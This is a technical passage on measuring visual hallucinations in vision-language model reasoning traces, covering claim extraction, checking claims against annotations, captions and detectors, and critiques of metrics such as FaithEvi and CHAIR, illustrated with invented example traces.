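Object lists also leave out most of what a VLM writes. In the answers Jing and colleagues studied, CHAIR found an average of 2.4 objects, while human annotators found 11.3 atomic facts. Checking whole sentences covers the missing details without an extraction step. Uppaal and colleagues do this with a judge that segments and labels the trace in one pass. But a sentence with one wrong color then counts the same as a sentence that is entirely wrong.

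Larger units also produce higher rates from the same errors. Suppose that each claim is false with probability *p*, independently of the others. A text with *k* claims then contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 27% of three-claim sentences and 88% of twenty-claim traces will contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster, which narrows the gaps between these rates, but a hallucination rate is still hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per claim, per sentence or per trace.

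For an audit of training data, atomic claims seem worth the extra time because they show which kinds of claims go wrong and where. The time isn't prohibitive, since FaithScore takes about 4 seconds for a long answer, including the check against the image, whereas a human annotator takes about 212 seconds.

### How extraction errors change the rate

An extractor can miss a claim, invent one, lose a negation or present a hypothesis as an assertion. It can also list a claim twice or overlook a retraction. In the invented trace, where the correct rate is 1 in 6, or 17%, single errors have these effects:

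| Error | Example | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed false claim | "The apples are red" is absent | 0 of 5, or 0% |
| Missed true claim | "The bowl is blue" is absent | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Invented claim | "The apples are on a plate" appears | 2 of 7, or 29% |
| Duplicate | "There are two apples" appears twice | 1 of 7, or 14% |
| Lost negation | "There is fruit besides the two apples" counts as asserted | 2 of 6, or 33% |
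| Hypothesis turned into an assertion | "The bowl holds grapes" counts as asserted | 2 of 7, or 29% |
| Overlooked retraction | "There is a pear behind the bowl" counts as asserted | 2 of 7, or 29% |

The effects are smaller over a large dataset, and some of them cancel out. Let *F* and *T* be the numbers of false and true claims in the traces, and *r*_F and *r*_T the shares of each that the extractor finds. Let *I* be the number of claims it invents and *q* the share of those that are false. With a perfect checker, the measured rate is

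(*r*_F *F* + *q I*) / (*r*_F *F* + *r*_T *T* + *I*)

If the extractor invents no claims and misses true and false ones equally often, the measured share of false claims will be right no matter how many it misses. If it misses one kind more often, the share will be biased. In *OmniHallu* (2026), the claims GPT-4.1 extracted from 300 samples covered 92% of those on human reference lists. At that coverage, an extractor would miss 8 claims out of 100. If 10 of the 100 were false, the measured share could range from 2.2% (all 8 missed claims false) to 10.9% (all 8 true). Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor can't tell from coverage alone where in this range the result lies.

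Invented claims seem to be a smaller problem, at least in short texts. Jing and colleagues sampled 100 cases and found that 2% of ChatGPT's atomic facts weren't in the original answers. If the true error rate were 10%, the measured rate would be between 9.8% and 11.8%. Duplicates are more common. The list for the skateboard answer contained both "The skateboard is positioned on a ramp" and "The skateboard is on a ramp". *OmniHallu* reports a mean redundancy of 1.15, which probably means GPT-4.1 wrote about 15% more claims than it needed.

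Errors in status are likely to distort the audit of reasoning traces the most, and they nearly always raise the measured rate of false claims. A careful model considers several possibilities, most of them false, and denies the presence of things that are absent. If the extractor drops the "might" or the "no", the false possibilities and correct denials become false assertions, and the audit penalizes the traces that do the most checking. For example, a trace with 20 claims, 2 of them false, has a rate of 10%. If it also considers 5 false possibilities and the extractor treats them as assertions, the rate rises to 7 in 25, or 28%.

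The extractor's prompt can also cause this error. An instruction to restate hedged claims as direct assertions would be reasonable for image descriptions, since "there appears to be a dog" does report a dog. In a trace, the same instruction would turn the grapes into a hallucination. An auditor who adapts a prompt written for captions should look for such an instruction and replace it with a status field.

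Negation needs an explicit field too. One baseline in *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026), which combines a learned model with rules, identifies how far a negation extends but doesn't return the denied object. An auditor needs to know that object to check the denial.

### Testing an extractor on hand-labeled traces

Most of the accuracy figures above come from captions and short answers, so they don't measure how well an extractor handles a long trace. To measure that, an auditor can take a small random sample of traces, have people list each claim and its status, and compare their list with the extractor's. Precision is the share of extracted claims that match one on the human list, and recall is the share of claims on the human list that the extractor found.

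Suppose an extractor returns nine claims for the invented trace. It finds every claim in the table except the red apples, but it lists the grapes as asserted, counts the two apples twice and invents a plate under them. Seven of the nine claims match the table in content, so precision is 78%, and the table has eight claims, so recall is 88%. If the status must match as well, precision falls to 67% and recall to 75%. The hallucination rate from this list would be 2 in 8, or 25%, which isn't far from the correct 17%. An auditor who looked only at that rate would not notice that both counted hallucinations, the grapes and the plate, are the extractor's own errors, or that the real one, the red apples, is missing.

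The annotators should write their list of claims before they see the extractor's. Jing and colleagues gave annotators ChatGPT's facts to revise, which saves time but makes it easier to overlook whatever ChatGPT missed. For *Negation Through Affirmation*, two annotators labeled 400 short texts from scratch, using the text alone. Each labeled a different 200, so their agreement can't be measured. For an audit, it would be better to have both annotators label at least some of the same traces.

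Annotators probably often disagree about how to split an answer into facts. Jing and colleagues kept 1,380 facts that all three annotators had listed. At 11.3 facts per answer, their 180 answers would contain about 2,030. If both figures describe the same answers, about a third of the facts were missing from at least one annotator's list. Extracted claims should therefore be matched to human-written ones by meaning, and an extractor shouldn't lose credit for dividing one human-written claim into two correct ones.

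Fifty traces with eight claims each give 400 claims, enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within about 3 percentage points. But if only 10% of the claims are false, the estimate of *r*_F is based on 40 claims and could be off by about 9 points. Both margins are somewhat too narrow because errors within a trace tend to be correlated. It makes sense to add traces already known to contain visual errors and use them only to estimate *r*_F.

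Another test is to replace the extracted claims with human-corrected ones and see whether the final result improves. When Jing and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5 as the checker, the correlation between their metric and human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58. With OFA-EM, a weaker checker, it stayed at 0.32 after rounding. Better extraction is therefore likely to help mainly when the checker is good enough.

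## Checking claims against annotations, captions and detectors

Once the claims are in a table, a checker compares each one with a reference, which stands in for the truth about the image. The reference can be human labels, written descriptions, detector output or a VLM prompted to act as a judge. None of these covers everything in a picture, so the checker needs three verdicts. A claim is supported if the reference shows it is true, contradicted if the reference shows it is false, and undetermined otherwise.

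How an auditor treats undetermined claims can change the result a lot. Suppose that out of 100 claims, 70 are supported, 5 are contradicted and 25 are undetermined. If the settled verdicts are right, between 5% and 30% of the claims are false. Leaving out the undetermined claims gives 5 out of 75, or 6.7%, but this assumes that they are false as often as the others. It is safer to report all three counts.

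A list of annotations may leave out objects that are in the image. If annotators marked only animals and vehicles, the list can't show whether there is a lamp. An object's absence from the list contradicts a claim that it is present only if the annotators looked for that kind of object throughout the image. Supporting the claim "There is no pear" also requires a thorough search for pears, though one labeled pear is enough to contradict it.

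In the following table, a false alarm is a true claim that the checker flags, and a miss is a false claim that it passes.

| Reference | Claims it can decide | How it gives a verdict | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object labels and masks | Existence, count and simple positions, within a fixed list of classes | Match the name to a class, then count or compare regions | A person in the background whom no annotator marked | A "motorcycle" that is really a scooter |
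| Scene graph | Existence, attributes, relations and some actions | Find the object, then look up its attributes and relations | A true relation that the graph omits or words differently | A claim matched to the wrong one of two similar objects |
| Human-written dense caption | Any type, if the writer covered it | A language model compares the claim with the caption | A true detail that the writer left out | A claim that repeats the writer's mistake |
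| Open-vocabulary detector or segmenter | Existence, count, position and, less reliably, simple attributes | Compare confidence with a threshold, then count or compare regions | A small, hidden or rare object | A muffin that looks like a dog |

### Object labels and masks

Labels from COCO, a photo dataset with 80 object classes, would settle two of the six final claims in the invented trace about the apples and the bowl. Two "apple" boxes support the count, and their positions support the claim that the apples are to the left of the bowl. The one false claim is that the apples are red, but the labels can't show that it is wrong because they don't include colors. They also can't settle the retracted claim about the pear, because COCO has no pear class.

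COCO's annotators were supposed to mark every object in the 80 classes, but they made mistakes. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabeled the 500 COCO images behind POPE, a benchmark that asks VLMs whether a given object is in an image. Of the objects that COCO lists as present, 9.3% were absent and another 13.8% were ambiguous, such as a teddy bear labeled as a bear. Of the objects it doesn't list, only 1.7% were present and 4.3% were ambiguous. The annotators had overlooked, for example, people behind glass and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw.

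An audit checks objects that a model claims to see, and those are more likely to be present than objects picked from a list, so "not listed" is weaker evidence of absence in an audit than a 1.7% error rate suggests. One version of POPE asks about 1,500 unlisted objects that are common in the dataset, and 39 of them (2.6%) were present. The VLM Ovis2-8B answered "yes" for 74 of the 1,500. If it had spotted all 39, more than half of its apparent hallucinations would be annotation errors. For InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" 229 times, the share could be at most 17%. Annotation errors may therefore make up a larger share of the apparent hallucinations of better models.

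Missing annotations affect count claims more, because a single overlooked object can change the verdict. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people search COCO's 5,000 validation images again for every object in the 80 classes, which raised the number of boxes by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. In a separate check of 600 images, experts estimated that the original annotations lacked 13.1% of the visible objects and the new ones 6.1%. Adding the missing 13.1% would increase the number of boxes by only about 15%. Different labeling conventions may explain some of the remaining increase, since the new annotators also labeled groups that COCO had set aside.

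Most of the missing objects are small. Penquitt and colleagues found 16,219 missing boxes by the looser of two standards, but only 2,685 when they restricted the comparison to objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was at least 80% certain according to the annotators' votes. COCO's labels are therefore a reasonable reference for counting three large dogs but a poor one for counting a crowd. A cautious rule is to treat the number of labeled objects as a minimum. If COCO has nine boxes for people, that contradicts a claim that there are five people but leaves a claim of twelve undetermined.

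Penquitt and colleagues also collected at least 11 votes on the class of each object and kept the distribution. An auditor could mark a claim as undetermined when the votes are split. If 6 people see a bicycle and 5 see a motorcycle, a trace shouldn't be penalized for using either word.

### Scene graphs and written descriptions

A scene graph lists the objects in an image along with their attributes and relations, such as "plate, white" or "woman, beside, man", so it can be used to check claims that object labels alone can't settle. In *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Visual Genome, a dataset with human-annotated scene graphs, to build reasoning steps with known locations. A typical question is about the color of the plate in the hand of the woman beside the man, and the steps locate the man, the woman and the plate in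 turn.

To connect region descriptions to objects, they compared boxes by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

Two boxes of the same size that overlap by half have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1/3, because the shared half counts once in the total area. Wu and colleagues accept a match only if exactly one region overlaps the object enough. An auditor can also calculate IoU for traces that contain coordinates.

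A claim can be true even if its box is in the wrong place. On this dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 73.1% of questions correctly but scored 56.8% on the consistency of its answers with its boxes. The 72B version scored 74.8% and 39.0%. Wu and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign of hallucination. But one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, got 64.0% of the answers and none of the boxes right, which suggests that it couldn't write coordinates in the expected format. Some of the gap in the larger models may have the same cause.

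Scene graphs also omit attributes and relations, and these gaps are harder to notice than a missing object. If the graph lists a plate only as "white", it contradicts "The plate is red", because a plate normally has one main color, but it leaves "The plate is round" undetermined. A missing relation doesn't contradict a claim either, because annotators don't record how every pair of objects is related. A checker can sometimes compute "left of" or "above" from the bounding boxes, but 2D boxes don't show whether one object is behind another.

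Human-written dense captions, such as those in DOCCI, can cover almost any kind of claim, including the text on a sign. A language model reads the caption and the claim and decides whether the caption implies the claim, rules it out or does neither. The prompt has to state that an unmentioned detail is undetermined, or the model may treat it as false. Some omissions are evidence that a detail is absent, but a checker has no sound way to tell which ones. A writer who describes a quiet street in 150 words would probably mention an elephant but might not mention a drain cover.

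### Detectors and segmenters

An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a phrase and returns boxes with confidence scores. A segmenter returns masks, which mark the pixels of each object. Because the phrase can be almost anything, these models can check objects that no annotator listed.

Checking a false claim means asking the detector for something that isn't there, and a detector that only looks for the best match will tend to choose the most pear-like thing in the picture. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, address this with a separate estimate of whether the object is present at all. The score of each candidate region is

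*P*(object is in the image) × *P*(region matches | object is in the image)

If the model gives a 0.2 probability that the image contains a pear, a region with a match score of 0.9 gets a final score of only 0.18, because the two are multiplied. Carion and colleagues also trained SAM 3 on hard negatives, which are phrases for absent objects, chosen because an earlier version of the model wrongly detected them. For each phrase, human or AI verifiers checked whether the masks covered every instance, which should make the model more useful for checking claims about counts.

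SAM 3 accepts only short noun phrases, such as "red apple". A checker could search for "apple" and "red apple" separately and treat much lower confidence for "red apple" as evidence against the color. Many detectors handle longer descriptions poorly. In *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025), detectors given a full caption often returned false boxes for individual words in it. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that performance varied even between prompts with similar meanings, so it makes sense to try several wordings before rejecting a claim.

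*T-Rex-Omni* (2025) points out that detectors are known to struggle with rare objects and objects that look alike. On LVIS, a dataset with over a thousand object categories, many of them rare, SAM 3 reached an average precision of 48.8 without training on that dataset, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. This score suggests that there is plenty of room for error outside the common classes, though it doesn't mean that SAM 3 overlooks half of all objects, because average precision combines finding objects, outlining them and ranking them by confidence.

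In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a huge web collection for images in which VLMs see objects that aren't there. They counted an object as absent if the detector OWLv2 gave it a confidence below 0.1. They acknowledge that the pipeline risks errors because it uses no human labels.

An audit would flag the same kind of disagreement between a VLM and a detector, but a larger share of its flags would probably be false alarms, where the detector wrongly rejects a true claim. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that lack the object, whereas most object claims in an ordinary trace are probably true.

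The detection threshold depends on what the auditor wants to show. Augustin and colleagues set theirs very low to be sure that an object was absent. When Acuna and colleagues ran a detector over the images for Long Grounded Thoughts, they kept only detections above 0.9 to be sure that the objects were present. That left about 11 labels per image, and an object missing from those labels could easily be in the picture. An audit needs both kinds of threshold. A score above the higher one supports a claim that an object is present, a score below the lower one counts against it, and a score between them leaves it undetermined.

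### FaithEvi

Li and colleagues use two thresholds in FaithEvi, which scores each step of a trace by whether the objects it mentions are in the image. A language model extracts the objects, and two models then check each one. The first is CLIP, which turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, with a small added network that estimates the probability *c*_p that the object is present. Li and colleagues call this "preference polling". The second is the detector GroundingDINO, which contributes the confidence *c*_g of its best box. The combined score is

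*c* = 0.7 *c*_p + 0.3 *c*_g

An object scores 0 if *c* is below 0.4, 1 if *c* is above 0.6, and *c* otherwise. The step's score is the average over its objects, and the trace's score is the average over its steps.

With these weights, the verdict depends much more on the polling network than on the detector. If *c*_p is above 0.86, the object counts as present even if GroundingDINO finds nothing, assuming an empty result scores 0. If *c*_p is below 0.14, the object counts as absent no matter how confident the detector is.

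Li and colleagues trained that network on 9,000 POPE questions and report 99.80% accuracy on 9,000 POPE test questions. This is surprisingly high. The standard COCO version of POPE has only 9,000 questions in total, and by Neuhaus and Hein's count about 5.5% of its labels, or roughly 495, are wrong. If Li and colleagues tested on this version, their network disagreed with only 18 labels, so it must have reproduced nearly all the wrong ones. The most likely explanation is that the training and test questions overlap. Li and colleagues say the network also worked reliably on other images but give no figures, which matters because traces mention many things outside COCO's 80 classes.

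FaithEvi probably rejects many objects that are in the images. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, three VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 45.7% and 48.2% on it across four benchmarks. Li and colleagues conclude that current models often reason about things the image doesn't support. But if FaithEvi's verdicts were accurate, about half of the objects in these traces would be missing from the images, which is hard to believe. In Neuhaus and Hein's corrected test, which used a different task and mostly different models, at least 79% of each model's "yes" answers were right, even though more than half of the objects asked about were absent.

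The human validation covers only the extraction step, so it doesn't settle this. Twenty-five annotators read 50 passages and judged whether the extracted objects appeared in the text. Of the 7,550 judgments, 99.42% were positive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't conduct a large human evaluation of the step or trace scores.

FaithEvi also checks only whether objects exist. One of its motivating examples is a trace that calls a black bicycle yellow because a yellow bus is nearby. The extraction prompt specifies nouns without adjectives, so FaithEvi would look for a bicycle, find one and pass the claim. The prompt also has no field for denials, so a trace that correctly says "There is no dog" would probably get a lower score for it.

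Li and colleagues then use the same checks to improve traces. Their method, FaithAct, gives the VLM each object's result and has it rewrite its reasoning using only the objects that passed. Scores rose to between 51.7% and 58.9%, but some increase was to be expected because FaithAct removes the objects FaithEvi would reject. Accuracy on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on FaithEvi. It rose from 70.1% to 74.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and changed by less than half a point for the other two models.

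The same overlap complicates a comparison of detectors. When Li and colleagues replaced GroundingDINO with SAM 3 in FaithAct, performance on RealWorldQA fell by about 5 points. They suggest that the method needs a model specialized in locating objects. But if FaithEvi still used GroundingDINO to compute the scores, as their description of the ablations implies, SAM 3 was at a disadvantage, because its detections could have been more accurate and still matched GroundingDINO's less often.

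### An agent that locates objects

In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang and colleagues wanted training traces that give the location of each important object. They had a VLM control SAM 3, because a single search often fails on a description like "the red car in the back row". The traces came from VLMs that had the images, so they aren't caption-bridged. Zhang and colleagues kept only the traces with correct answers.

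For each object, the VLM receives the image, a name and some context, and has four actions available:

1. Search with a short noun phrase, for which SAM 3 returns candidate masks and confidence scores.
2. Inspect candidates in the full image and in a close-up, and accept or reject each one.
3. Select the final masks.
4. Report that it found no valid object.

If a search finds nothing or returns confusing candidates, the VLM can change the phrase and try again. It can't write coordinates itself, so every location comes from a SAM 3 mask. Zhang and colleagues used two stronger VLMs to retry the objects that weren't located. If an object still couldn't be found, they removed it from the list of located objects.

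The removed objects would be the most interesting to audit, because some of them may not exist. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many objects their pipeline removed. The pipeline isn't meant to judge claims, and it seems to leave the sentence about a removed object in the trace, without coordinates. The drop from 24,645 source questions to 19,909 final traces can't be used as a hallucination rate, since it includes wrong answers and formatting problems.

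They also don't report a human check of the masks, so the evidence for the masks' quality is indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B on the traces and then rewarded it during RL for placing its boxes where the masks were. This reward raised accuracy on all six benchmarks compared with the same training without it, for example from 34.9% to 37.7% on MultihopSpatial, which tests multi-step spatial reasoning. If most of the masks had been wrong, rewarding agreement with them would probably not have helped. But the gains were small on some benchmarks, and we can't tell from them whether 2% or 15% of the masks are wrong.

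For points rather than boxes, the reward uses a score that would also suit count claims. Each point must fall inside a different mask. With TP correct points, FP extra points and FN masks without a point, the score is

F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN)

If there are three mugs and the model marks all three plus a vase, F1 is 6/7, or about 0.86. A plain count would show only that the model found four mugs instead of three, but the points also show which object it marked by mistake.

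An auditor could adapt the agent by keeping the cases where it fails and marking those claims as undetermined until a person or a second checker has looked at them. The agent should be allowed to change its search phrase to a synonym but not to a broader term, because a VLM looking for a nonexistent pear might try "fruit", find an apple and accept it. Changing the phrase freely helps when the object is known to exist, but an audit can't assume that it does.

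### When the checker shares a source with the data

A checker can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Long Grounded Thoughts based its questions on boxes drawn by Grounded-SAM, which combines a detector with a segmenter. Suppose the detector mislabeled a rock as a sleeping dog. The language model may then write a question about what the dog is lying on, and the trace will probably mention a dog. An auditor who runs the same detector will get the same label and pass the claim.

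If 100 false claims all came from a detector's mistakes, the same detector with the same settings would pass nearly all of them. A second detector that makes unrelated mistakes, and wrongly confirms 10% of absent objects, would pass about 10. Real detectors are never fully independent, because they often learn from the same datasets and confuse the same look-alikes, so the number would fall somewhere in between.

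A tool with a different name may still rely on the same model. The Grounded-SAM pipeline used Florence-2, a small vision model, to produce the labels and confidence scores, so a checker built on Florence-2 would share its errors even if it used nothing else from the pipeline. Captions raise the same problem. The text-only model behind LongPerceptualThoughts reasoned from DOCCI captions, so checking its traces against those captions would show whether it had read them correctly, but not whether the captions were right. Before choosing a reference, an auditor should list every model and annotation used to build the dataset and look for a reference that isn't on the list.

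### Checking the caption and the image separately

Comparing each claim in a caption-bridged trace with the source caption is still useful if the auditor also checks the claim against the image using an independent reference. Together, the two results show where the claim came from.

| | Image supports the claim | Image contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Caption supports the claim** | Correct relay | Captioner error |
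| **Caption doesn't support the claim** | Correct guess | Reasoner's invention |

Suppose the caption reads "A woman in a green coat walks her dog past a bakery", but the coat is blue. If the trace mentions the dog, that is a correct relay of the caption's content. If it mentions the green coat, it repeats a captioner error. The trace may also add details that aren't in the caption. Saying the dog is on a leash is a correct guess if the picture shows one, and saying there are cakes in the window is an invention if the window is empty.

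The double check is a design for an audit, and these invented numbers show how it would work. Of 1,000 claims with a clear verdict, 850 are correct relays, 50 are captioner errors, 60 are correct guesses and 40 are inventions. The 90 wrong claims give a hallucination rate of 9%. The captions are wrong in 50 of the 900 claims taken from them (5.6%), while the reasoner is wrong in 40 of the 100 claims it added (40%). A more accurate captioner could prevent the 50 captioner errors. To reduce the 40 inventions, the developer could use more detailed captions or let the reasoner admit that a detail is missing, which the prompt for VLAA-Thinking forbids.

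The caption check should compare each claim with everything the reasoner read, which is often more than the caption. In VLAA-Thinking, the reasoner also read information from the source dataset, and in LongPerceptualThoughts and Long Grounded Thoughts it also read the VLM's opening thought. If the reasoner repeats an error from that opening thought, a check against the caption alone would wrongly conclude that the reasoner made it up. The auditor should also record whether the caption contradicts a claim or omits it, because a contradiction means the reasoner misread the caption and an omission means it guessed the detail.

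Claims that the image reference can't confirm or refute belong in a third column. There may be many, because a reasoner that fills gaps will often add small details, which annotations and detectors handle worst. For LongPerceptualThoughts, the DOCCI caption can't replace the image as the reference because it is already the source caption. Using it as both would make captioner errors and correct guesses impossible to detect.

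## Adapting CHAIR to reasoning text

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) compares the object words in a text with a list of the objects in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for single-sentence captions. Researchers still use it widely and now also apply it to reasoning traces, but the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that no metric of this kind has become standard. CHAIR counts some of the most careful sentences in a trace as errors if it is not adapted first.

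### How CHAIR scores a caption

The metric has two versions, one for object mentions and one for sentences:

CHAIR_I = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR_S = sentences with at least one hallucinated object / all sentences

One of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a picture without a bench. CHAIR finds a person, a cell phone and a bench, so CHAIR_I is 1/3 and CHAIR_S is 1/1.

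To find the objects, a program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO classes, so that "player", for example, becomes "person". Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* that without synonyms, the program would report a hallucination if the model wrote "dog" and the reference had only "puppy". The program ignores words that aren't on the list, and it has a rule for two-word names so that "hot dog" doesn't count as "dog".

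CHAIR counts an object as hallucinated if it is missing from the reference, which combines COCO's segmentation labels with the objects in several human captions of the same image. It uses both because each has gaps. COCO has a class for dining tables but not for coffee tables or side tables, and people call all of these "table". With the labels alone, CHAIR would count "table" as a hallucination when a model correctly uses it for a coffee table. The captions prevent this if at least one of them mentions the table. But caption writers leave out many objects that the labels include. Rohrbach and colleagues found higher hallucination rates when they used either source alone, and they considered those rates incorrect.

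Because CHAIR combines the sources, it also counts an object as correct when it isn't in the image but either source wrongly includes it. For a caption-bridged trace, the auditor has to check that the reference doesn't use the captions given to the reasoner.

In the original study, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the captioning model. Current evaluations use much longer texts. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), for example, prompts VLMs to describe 500 COCO images in detail and allows up to 512 tokens per description. This has made the "S" in CHAIR_S ambiguous. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) calls the score "sentence-level" but divides by the number of captions, while the formula in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) divides by the number of sentences. The two methods agree for one-sentence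 captions, but a five-sentence description with one error scores 100% under the first and 20% under the second.

### A trace about a kitchen

Suppose the reference for a picture of a kitchen lists a person, a dining table, a cup, a chair and a bowl. A model writes this trace, invented for illustration:

> A person is sitting on a chair at a table. I can see a cup and a knife. No, the second one is just a shadow. There is no dog. There is an oven in the background.

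CHAIR counts seven object words. The knife, the dog and the oven aren't in the reference, so CHAIR_I is 3/7, or 43%. But in the trace, the dog is described as absent and the claim about the knife is later withdrawn. That leaves five objects claimed to be present. Only the oven is missing from the reference, so the rate is 1/5, or 20%. If the oven is visible in the picture and the annotators overlooked it, the rate is 0.

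| Counting rule | Objects counted | Hallucinated | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word matching | Person, chair, table, cup, knife, dog, oven | Knife, dog, oven | 3/7 (43%) |
| Only objects that the trace asserts and doesn't retract | Person, chair, table, cup, oven | Oven | 1/5 (20%) |
| The same, with the oven added to the reference | Person, chair, table, cup, oven | None | 0/5 (0%) |

Reading the text more accurately lowers the rate from 43% to 20%, but only a better reference can remove the rest. To estimate how much the reference contributes, one can run CHAIR on text written by people who saw the image, which *From Pixels to Prompts* describes as a common control for annotation noise. If the human texts score 5% and the model's traces score 8%, many of the model's apparent errors are probably false alarms. The human texts can't be captions used in the reference, because those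 would automatically score zero.

### Counting rules for traces

Plain word matching also makes mistakes in the model's favor. If the kitchen trace had begun with "There is no person", CHAIR would have counted "person" as a correct mention. An auditor can avoid both kinds of mistake by taking objects from a claim table that records status, while keeping CHAIR's synonym list and reference.

Denials should have a separate count. If the correct denial of the dog counted as a sixth claim, the kitchen rate would be 1/6, or 17%. That is reasonable as a rate for all claims about existence, but it isn't comparable with CHAIR_I, which covers only objects that a text presents as being there. The retracted knife should also have its own count, because a student model would still learn to write it. The full result for the kitchen trace is then one false object among five asserted, one false object retracted,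 and one correct denial.

Status doesn't solve every problem with matching words. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shirt with the words "cat in the house" on it, for which CHAIR would report a cat. They also found that two of their VLMs seemed to hallucinate oranges frequently because the models were using "orange" to describe a color. They removed the word from their main analysis, which didn't change their conclusions. In an audit of traces about fruit, removing it could hide real errors. An extractor that reads the whole sentence should be able to distinguish the color from the fruit, and the words on a shirt from an animal.

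Objects named in the question or the answer options need separate treatment. If a question asks what is next to the cup and offers a knife, a fork, a spoon and a phone, a trace that considers each option will mention all four. If only one is in the picture, plain matching will report three hallucinations. Recording status prevents this error for options that the trace rejects.

When a trace repeats objects that the question presupposes, its hallucination rate comes out too low. Suppose a trace asserts ten objects. Six come from the question and are present, and one of the other four is not in the image. The overall rate is 10%, but the rate for objects the model contributed is 25%. Both rates are worth reporting.

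A prompt can also name an object that isn't in the image. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), which is about hallucinations caused by prompts, includes a test in which the evaluator must decide whether a caption indicates that a target object is present, not just whether it mentions the object. The same test would suit a trace that repeats an object from the question.

Repetition can greatly raise or lower the rate. If the kitchen trace mentioned the oven three more times, the rate would be 4/8 (50%) by mention but still 1/5 (20%) by object. If it mentioned the cup 20 times and the oven only once, the rate by mention would be 1/24 (4%). Traces often return to the objects that matter for the question, so repetition will affect the rate more often than in captions. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* counts mentions, while Chen, Yang and colleagues use only the first mention of each object in a caption.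 For an audit, it seems best to count each object once per trace for the main rate and also report the rate by mention.

Auditors also need to decide how to combine traces. If one trace has 2 false objects out of 4 and another has 2 out of 40, pooling the counts, as CHAIR_I does, gives 4/44, or 9%. Averaging the two traces' rates gives 28%. The pooled rate is the chance that a randomly chosen object claim is false. It depends mostly on the longer traces, so an audit of a dataset with very uneven trace lengths should probably report both rates.

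### Reporting coverage

A model can improve its CHAIR scores by mentioning fewer objects. To detect this, *ReWEIGH the Evidence* also reports object recall, the share of reference objects that the captions mention, and combines it with precision, which is 1 − CHAIR_I:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When only asserted objects are counted, the kitchen trace has a precision of 80%. It mentions four of the five reference objects, all but the bowl, so its recall and F1 are also 80%. If it had mentioned only the person, its precision would be 100% and its recall 20%, for an F1 of 33%.

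Recall is less useful for traces than for captions. A caption should cover the main objects in a picture, but a trace that answers a question about the cup need not mention the bowl, so low recall may only mean that the question was narrow. An auditor can instead report the number of asserted objects per trace. If a new version of a dataset has half the hallucination rate but also half as many object claims, the rate may have fallen simply because the traces describe less.

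The audit should also report how many visual claims CHAIR can check, because an object list covers only a small share of them. In a trace about a bar chart, CHAIR may find no objects, so the rate is 0/0. A program that records this undefined rate as zero will make a dataset with many charts look very accurate.

Using CHAIR on other images requires a new object list. Dai and colleagues built one for NoCaps, a set of captioned images with 600 object classes, by merging narrow classes into broader ones until 139 were left. Broad classes reduce false alarms from differences in wording, but they hide mistakes. If "poodle" and "chihuahua" both become "dog", CHAIR can't detect that a model confused the two.

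### Why CHAIR_S misleads on long traces

When researchers calculate CHAIR_S for whole texts, it rises with the number of claims in each text, like any per-trace error rate. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 18% of traces with 10 claims will contain an error, compared with about 70% of traces with 60 claims.

CHAIR_S can rank models in the wrong order. A model with a 1% error rate that writes 60 claims per trace will have an error in 45% of its traces, while a model with a 3% error rate that writes 10 claims per trace will have one in only 26%. The second model gets the better score, although its claims are false three times as often.

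The two versions of CHAIR can diverge widely in practice. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained the VLM MM-Eureka-7B with two methods for reducing hallucination. CHAIR_I was 5.4% for both, but CHAIR_S was 29.0% for one and 21.3% for the other. The model with the lower CHAIR_S may mention fewer objects per response, or its errors may be concentrated in fewer responses. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the number of mentions per response would help.

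Some researchers limit the length of the texts. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* cuts captions off at 512 tokens for this reason, while *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) has a limit of 140, so the scores in the two papers aren't comparable. A limit also doesn't correct for differences in length among texts shorter than the limit. In a trace, it can also remove a retraction but keep the false claim. If the kitchen trace stopped after two sentences, for example, it would lose the retraction, and the knife would be an ordinary hallucination.

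A rate per claim corrects for the number of claims, but it can still grow with length if later claims are less accurate, as they seem to be in captions. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether the position of an object's first mention predicts whether the object is hallucinated. If we pick one hallucinated and one real object at random from LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, the hallucinated one comes later about 83% of the time. The average for six VLMs was about 80%. Position alone predicted hallucinations about as well as several methods that use a model's internal signals.

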